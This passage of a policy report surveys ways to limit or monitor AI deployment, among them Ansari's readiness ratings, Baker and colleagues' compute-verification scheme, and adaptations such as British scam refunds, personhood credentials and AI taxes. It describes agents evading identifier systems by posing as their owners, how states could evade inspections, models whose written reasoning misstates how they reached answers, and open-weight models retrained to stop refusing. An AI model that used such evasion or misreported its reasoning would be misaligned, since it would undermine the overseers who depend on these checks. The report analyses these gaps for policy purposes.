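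The easiest way for an agent to evade an identifier system is to leave out its identifier and pose as a person. An agent that uses its owner's browser and password looks much like the owner. Identifiers therefore work only if services require every visitor to either show one or prove they are human. Owners could also hire people to lend their names, much as thieves recruit money mules. And identifiers wouldn't reduce the volume of messages when 10,000 people each use AI to write one honest complaint.

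### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

Ansari's September 2026 paper sorts twenty measures for limiting or monitoring the running of models into three groups. Six are for monitoring, which produces evidence about what a system is doing. Seven are for verification, which gives others reason to trust that evidence, and seven are for enforcement, which restricts what the system can do. Ansari started with 27 candidates and kept those that had at least one academic source and one piece of evidence from a provider and differed enough from the rest.

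| Readiness rating | What it means | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Limits on each customer's requests |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration | 2 | A secure part of a chip that certifies which model ran |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 | A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
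| Speculative | The idea exists only on paper | 1 | Energy use per request as a warning sign |

Methods with the highest rating still have weaknesses. Token counting earns that rating because every provider counts tokens for billing. A regulator could fairly soon require companies to report those counts, but would have to trust that they were accurate. Access to a model's written reasoning also earns the highest rating, although researchers have found that the reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

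To test the ratings, Ansari asked an engineer who hadn't worked on the paper to rate seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two agreed on five (71%) and differed by one step on the other two, with the engineer more cautious both times. Given how often each of them used each rating, chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was therefore 0.53. A version that treats one-step differences as minor, which Ansari had chosen in advance, gives 0.74. With only seven mechanisms, changing a single rating moves that figure by about 0.13, so the test is mild support at best.

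Ansari also rated how well each mechanism would work against developers, companies that deploy models, users, and people who modify models, at three levels of skill and resources. Nobody checked these ratings independently, but they are more informative than the readiness scale because they show which actors each mechanism would not work against. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against an unsophisticated user, six against a moderately capable one and three against a highly capable one.

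None of the measures Ansari assesses is adequate against a state that runs its own models. Seventeen fail outright, mostly because they rely on a provider to keep honest records and apply its own rules, and a state can avoid such providers by running models in its own data centres. Ansari gives partial credit to secure chip enclaves, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits. The credit for rate limits looks generous, because a government with enough chips can reach a large scale without a commercial platform.

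### Could states check one another?

A government may refuse to limit its own agents if a rival country could use more agents to overtake its economy or army. Baker and colleagues examine how rivals could verify compliance with agreed rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. Organisations would first declare which large computing clusters they own and how they use them. Inspectors would then have to establish that:

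- The chips really did the declared work.
- That work complied with the rules.
- Nobody used the declared chips for other large-scale work.
- Nobody had hidden a large cluster elsewhere.

A country that wanted to cheat would choose the violation that inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting each of the first three kinds of violation but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a country that hid a cluster would have a 70% chance of escaping detection.

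Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to make the checks. Chips could record their own activity, devices could read the traffic between chips, and sensors could compare a data centre's power use with its declared work. Governments could also protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies. The three methods that depend on people could be used soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal employees and threatened the others. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

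An inspector could confirm that a particular model produced an answer by running the same request again and comparing the results. But a model may not give exactly the same answer twice, so the operator has to control the sources of variation. Somebody also has to store users' requests until the inspector chooses a sample, which creates a collection of private data that spies or criminals may want to steal.

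The proposal covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand H100s could run about 80,000 copies of the example model, while a propaganda campaign with 1,000 personas would need about 25 chips. Power sensors accurate to within 2% could also miss the work of 2,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000. Baker and colleagues suggest that only monitoring activity inside the chips or traffic between them might detect small deployments.

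Such an agreement could therefore eventually help two countries limit very large workforces of agents, but it wouldn't stop either from running fraud or influence operations. Inspectors would also check compliance with technical rules, such as a requirement to test a model before releasing it widely. They could confirm that a country used no more than an agreed amount of compute, but not that the limit had protected anyone's job. Chips and software will keep improving, so Baker and colleagues doubt that states could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They expect verification to provide time to prepare defences.

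### Models on private computers

People who run open-weight models on their own computers can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. Controls outside the model, such as separate filters or account suspensions, still work after retraining only if someone other than the user operates them, which is not the case on a private computer.

Identity checks still cover people who run open-weight models on rented chips, although the cloud company may see only how many chips they use. For people who own their hardware, Ansari's fallback is to control the chips. Even MIRI's strict draft treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size could run about 650 copies of the example model. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale use from their scheme partly because inspecting it could require intrusive checks of consumer hardware.

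Monitoring commercial services can push some harmful users towards private models, as happened with some users Anthropic banned. But not all of them will bother to switch or know how. The criminals in Hughes and colleagues' study mostly used commercial products, so monitoring those products still protects people from many less determined offenders. This protection will shrink as good models become easier to run at home.

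### Privacy and lost benefits

Ansari compares checking individual requests to surveillance of communications, and considers it more intrusive than checking a company's training runs. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and a government that could search those conversations for fraud could also search them for dissent. It is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow monitoring detailed enough to be effective, and this probably varies by country.

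A regulator could collect only the number of tokens each customer uses. This would reveal much less, but the regulator couldn't tell a translation service from a propaganda operation of the same size. Alternatively, both sides could agree on a program that examines the data inside a secure part of a chip and reports only whether the data passed a test. The regulator would learn whether a company applied the required safeguards, but wouldn't see anyone's messages. This method relies on the same hardware security that Baker and colleagues consider vulnerable, and a false result could embarrass either side.

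Control over chips also gives power to whoever holds it. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, his scheme looks much like the nationalisation of computing. If chips stop working without a licence, a government could shut down the systems of a newspaper or an opposition party. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action, which would make abuse harder but slow the response to an emergency.

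Limits on total use would affect the most people, because most inference is presumably useful or at least harmless. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-5 can do an hour-long software task for $40 to $99 less than an engineer, not counting the cost of checking the result. A limit that prevented a million such tasks a day would cost up to $99 million a day, though less if firms gave up their least valuable tasks first. Some of that money would go to engineers as wages, which may be what a government wants. But a uniform limit would also restrict medical research and translation, and, like a chip shortage, it might not stop profitable scams.

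## What protects people if deployment is not limited?

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home escapes a provider's controls, but a fraudster still needs a bank account to receive the money, and an office still has to process large numbers of documents. Governments and companies can add protections at these points that work the same way whichever model was used. British rules on payment fraud have the best evidence. Most of the other measures are proposals, or older policies that nobody has tested against AI on a large scale.

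### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five steps. Someone develops a capability, other people get access to it, one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Training caps and provider controls act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three, without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

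In the paper's example of spear phishing, a company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and requiring a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. To remedy the damage of a theft, it can keep false documents on its servers, so that anyone who buys the stolen files doesn't know which ones to trust.

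If three measures each independently halved the damage, an eighth would remain. But a criminal with cheap automation could restore the original damage by sending eight times as many emails. Measures that block a fixed share of attacks let more damage through as deployment scale grows. Measures tied to something AI doesn't make cheaper, such as bank accounts or real people, should remain more effective.

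Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and make no claim that each would work.

### Stopping payments and repaying victims

In an authorised push payment scam, the victim is deceived into sending money. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to repay eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The receiving bank's half matters most for automated fraud, because gangs depend on money mules' accounts, and the banks that hold those accounts now pay for failing to notice them.

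Banks responded with closer monitoring, warnings, specialist teams and payment holds. A hold delays a suspicious transfer so that staff can question the customer before the money leaves. Many banks also compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. This check should catch a scammer who poses as a well-known company, but it won't help if the victim expects to pay a stranger.

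The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which found that scam losses in the rule's first year were about 21% (£73 million a year) lower than in 2023, after seasonal adjustment. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, and rose again in spring and summer 2025 as small purchase scams increased. Cheap automation would produce that kind of rise, though the evaluation doesn't attribute it to AI.

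The rule applied to all the firms at once, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics relied on differences between firms instead. The five firms receiving the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five receiving the least cut it by 23% at most. This is what one would expect if the rule worked, but firms with unusually bad figures often move back towards the average anyway. In its announcement, the PSR credits the policy with the whole £73 million, which is a stronger claim than the evaluation makes.

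Some of the fraud may also have shifted to payments abroad. Losses on scam payments to foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that the policies cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the entire £39 million rise were displaced fraud, that benefit would become a loss of £10 million to £22 million. This calculation is pessimistic because domestic fraud might have grown without the rule, and because it leaves out the distress that people avoided.

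Victims got back 65% of their losses, up from 54%. The PSR (2026) gives a figure of 88% for the 18 months to March 2026 because it counts only the claims that qualify. Frontier Economics found no evidence that guaranteed refunds made customers careless, and only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. In Payment Expert (2026), a director at RedCompass Labs called the rule "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". She said this before the evaluation came out. The fall in losses is evidence against her view, though the possible shift abroad partly supports it.

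Telephone companies can make it harder to fake a caller's identity. Under an American system called STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts adds a digital signature to vouch for the caller's right to use the number shown, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. But a gang can rent its own number, and signatures can be lost when a call passes through older equipment. American regulators also ruled in 2024 that automated calls with AI voices need the recipient's consent, but this mainly restrains callers who want to obey the law. Neither control affects a romance scam that begins in a messaging app, and neither seems to have had an evaluation as thorough as Britain's.

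### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could require "proof of humanity" from anyone who opens an account. In the more careful designs, an issuer such as a government office checks once that someone is a real person who hasn't already enrolled, then gives that person one digital credential. A website can confirm that a visitor holds a valid credential without identifying the visitor. Each site receives a different code for the same person, so it can refuse a second account, but two sites can't match their records.

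If each account required a different person's credential, an operator who wanted 1,000 fake personas would need 1,000 people to lend theirs. At $20 each, that would cost $20,000 up front, compared with about $1,000 a day for the computing behind the personas' conversations. A foreign government could afford that, but many spammers couldn't. Whenever a persona was banned, the operator would have to find another person to lend a credential. An AI could still write all the posts, because the credential proves only that a person stands behind the account.

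The issuer needs data such as passport numbers or eye scans to recognise people who try to enrol twice, and a leak or court order could expose that data. Dissidents may not trust any issuer their government controls. Some honest people also lack documents. If 2% of a platform's 50 million users couldn't enrol, a rule requiring enrolment would shut out a million people. Nobody appears to have tested whether these credentials reduce influence campaigns in practice.

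For elections, Bernardi and colleagues also list public warnings, tools that detect AI content, and records that show when a camera took a picture and who edited it. Such records can help show that a photograph is genuine, but most genuine photographs don't have one, so a missing record is little evidence of a fake. The last resort is to hold the election again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done, though a government needs strong evidence to justify it.

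### Fees and limits on submissions

A refundable deposit costs careless senders more than careful ones. Suppose a software project asks for $20 with each security report and returns the money unless the report is junk. Someone whose reports are junk 5% of the time loses an average of $1 per report, while someone whose reports are junk 95% of the time loses $19. The deposit could deter a student who finds a serious flaw but doesn't have $20, and a maintainer who misjudged a good report would take an honest person's money.

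Fees don't work well as a filter when honest people have the most at stake. American federal courts already charge several hundred dollars to open a civil case, with waivers for people who can't pay, but filings by people without lawyers rose anyway. A higher fee would probably keep out poor plaintiffs with good claims.

A limit works better when everyone would gain if everyone sent less. In the earlier example, 1,000 job seekers applied for all 100 jobs because the others did. If a job site allowed each of them only 10 applications, every employer would get 100 applications again, and no applicant would fall behind by applying to fewer jobs. The site would have to detect people who use several accounts, though, and applicants could still write to employers directly.

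Evidence so far comes from scattered cases. Closing the curl project's bug bounty stopped the junk reports but did not end the high volume of reports, and arXiv's limit on submissions is too recent to judge.

### Taxing AI

Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so widespread job losses would cut that revenue just as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that taxes on consumption could become a main source of revenue if AI displaces workers. Their summary, *The future of tax policy* (2026), distinguishes AI services that people buy for themselves from the capital that firms use to produce other things. A tax on a family's AI tutor works like a sales tax, but a tax on the chips a drug company uses raises the cost of its research and may slow the growth needed to fund people's support.

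The usual objection to consumption taxes is that poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so they also pay a larger share of it in tax unless the government returns some of the money. Korinek and Lockwood also expect these taxes to become inadequate if autonomous AI systems eventually produce most of the economy's value and absorb a growing share of its resources. They treat taxing these systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. If the stock of AI systems grows by 10% a year, a government that takes 10% of it each year collects a steady amount. Taking 5% brings in half as much at first but more after about 15 years, because the stock keeps growing. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value the future.

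Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and that the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. It is hard to define what to tax, since the same data centre may run both a search engine and a chatbot. Companies can also move their computing to wherever taxes are lowest. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly argues that taxes on capital would often need international cooperation, because capital moves more easily than workers. A single country can more easily tax services sold to consumers, because the tax applies where the customer lives.

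There is little evidence from practice. Faivre and Cen cite a study suggesting that South Korea's "robot tax", a policy on tax credits for investment in automation, could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. But factory machines are easier to define and harder to move than AI software.

Economists also disagree about timing. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes from a model that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs, which could happen soon. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the case for a compute tax rests on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

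In the hypothetical economy with 100 workers, a 10% tax on the income from 200 chips would give each worker $10 a day on top of a $100 wage. With 20,000 chips, the same tax would give each worker $1,000 a day, provided the owners didn't move the chips abroad. A tax on AI could therefore pay for generous support once many chips were in use, but it would raise little while the first workers were losing their jobs.

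### Income support or full employment?

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that governments already know how to deal with inequality and insecurity, and that more productive technology makes the solutions easier to carry out. Rich countries already pay pensions and unemployment benefits and fund schools, and they could raise the amounts or widen eligibility.

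The main objection to universal payments is that money replaces only part of what a job provides. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, argues in *On AI* (Sperling, 2026) that plans for universal payments, including newer ones to give everyone shares in AI companies, give too little weight to the purpose and social contact that people get from work. He also expects that sending everyone equal sums would leave too little money for creating jobs. He sees full employment as a source of bargaining power because workers with several offers can demand better pay, although a guaranteed income also lets workers refuse bad jobs.

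Sperling wants to make full employment the goal. As Irwin and Brown summarise the plan, revenue from AI-driven productivity would fund jobs in caregiving, education and public services. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), a member of Congress proposed a similar mass employment programme funded by taxing AI.

The main objection to this approach is cost, as Sperling himself describes. In the 1930s, Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that cheques could be much cheaper than work programmes, which had to house, feed, transport and supervise people. For example, $100 billion could give $20,000 each to 5 million people, or employ 2 million at $50,000 each including supervision, though the 2 million would also produce something, such as care for children or old people. Roosevelt chose jobs, and Sperling cites data showing that participants in one programme, the Civilian Conservation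 Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. But they returned to an economy that needed their work, and people leaving a jobs programme in a heavily automated economy might not.

Humans may keep care jobs for longer than office jobs, because people often want to be looked after by a person. Workers in publicly funded jobs would still depend on the government's willingness to pay them. Neither cash payments nor these jobs would fully restore the influence people have when employers can't manage without them.

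### Keeping people in decisions

Governments could ban automated decisions in some high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. Bernardi and colleagues also describe rules that require human approval, and cite a 2023 US bill that would prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself. European data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

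An official can approve a decision without thinking about it. People tend to defer to automated advice, which is known as automation bias, and a system that is usually right encourages this. Suppose an official has to review 250 AI decisions a day, at just under two minutes each, and 5 of them are wrong. An official who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time and finishes early. Finding the 5 errors takes all day and may annoy a manager who bought the system to save time.

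Court filings provide real-world evidence of this failure. Whoever signs a legal filing is responsible for its contents, yet people keep signing filings that cite cases AI has invented. The known incidents can't show how often checking fails, because nobody knows how many people checked their filings properly.

A rule could go further and specify how much time reviewers get, what information they see, and whether they may overturn a decision without permission. An agency could also test reviewers by adding known errors to their queue. If they caught only one in ten, the agency would know that its human review was a formality. Staff would also need to decide some cases without AI, or they would eventually lose the skill to judge its work.

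Bernardi and colleagues add independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and powers to remove a harmful AI system from a role. A single country can impose all this on its own public offices, but it is harder to impose on companies whose foreign rivals don't pay for reviewers.

### Who pays when an agent does harm?

Companies that run agents may already be liable for what the agents do. Goemans and colleagues note that laws on product liability, consumer protection and negligence often make a company that builds a system on someone else's model responsible for the system's risks. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about fares that its website's chatbot gave a passenger.

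Liability gives the company that deploys an agent a reason to prevent errors too rare for any one customer to worry about. In the earlier example of rare $100 errors, the losses came to $1,000 per million tasks. A check that caught 80% of the errors would prevent $800 of those losses. At $500 per million tasks, the company would buy the check if it had to pay for the losses, but not otherwise.

Few people would sue over $100, however. The British reimbursement rule avoids this problem by requiring banks to pay without a lawsuit, and a regulator could require something similar for agents whose errors have a clear price. Liability works badly against a scammer nobody can find, or after a shared failure that costs more than the companies involved can pay. It also doesn't fit harms without an individual victim, such as crowded courts or fewer entry-level jobs. And when several firms contributed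 to an agent, somebody has to establish which of them was at fault.

### Evidence and the need for cooperation

| Measure | Evidence so far | Could one country act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds by banks, with shared liability | Before-and-after evaluation of a national rule | Yes, but some fraud may move to foreign accounts |
| Signed caller identity | In use, with little evidence about losses | Partly, since scammers can call from abroad |
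| Personhood credentials | Mostly proposals | Partly, since platforms operate across borders |
| Submission fees and limits | Scattered experience at single institutions | Yes, and one institution can do so |
| Taxes on consumers' AI services | Economic models and experience with sales taxes | Yes |
| Taxes on compute or AI capital | Economic models and a South Korean study of automation | Often not, since companies can move |
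| Income support | Long experience, but not with mass automation | Yes, if it can raise the money |
| Public jobs | Historical data on a 1930s programme | Yes, if it can raise the money |
| Mandatory human review | Field evidence that a signature is not enough | Yes in public offices, with more difficulty in business |
| Deployer liability | Existing law and early cases | Yes, for deployers with assets in the country |

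None of these entries is a randomised trial of a protection against AI. Even the British evaluation measures fraud of every kind and can't show how much of it used AI.

### Is adaptation too slow?

Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its consequences. The British payment rule was quick by comparison. The PSR finalised it in December 2023, it took effect the following October, and the evaluation appeared in July 2026. If the cost of a fixed AI task fell between fivefold and thirteenfold a year over the 31 months from the final rule to its evaluation, the task was roughly 60 to 750 times cheaper by the end.

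But banks didn't have to match that pace, because they were policing accounts and transfers, and a better or cheaper model doesn't create more money mules. The objection about speed is therefore much stronger against rules that depend on recognising AI text, which need constant revision, than against controls on payments.

It also applies less to jobs than to fraud and flooding, if large organisations adopt AI slowly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects jobs to change radically. Slow adoption could give governments several years to prepare. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, adds that governments can justify starting now without knowing which forecast about work is right. For instance, a government could pass a law that automatically extends unemployment benefits when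 unemployment rises above a certain level. If AI never caused mass unemployment, the law would cost little.

Institutions that face a flood of documents have less time, so they may need emergency powers to limit submissions before anyone has evaluated the best way to do it.

Delay does the most damage when a harm is hard to reverse. A bank that acts late can still refund a victim's money, but a government that waited as long to protect human decision-making might have no staff left who could take the decisions back. Bernardi and colleagues warn that the unrest after a major disruption of the labour market could be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. They therefore want developers to release stronger models in stages, so that institutions have time to prepare. Staged release can't help with models that are already public.
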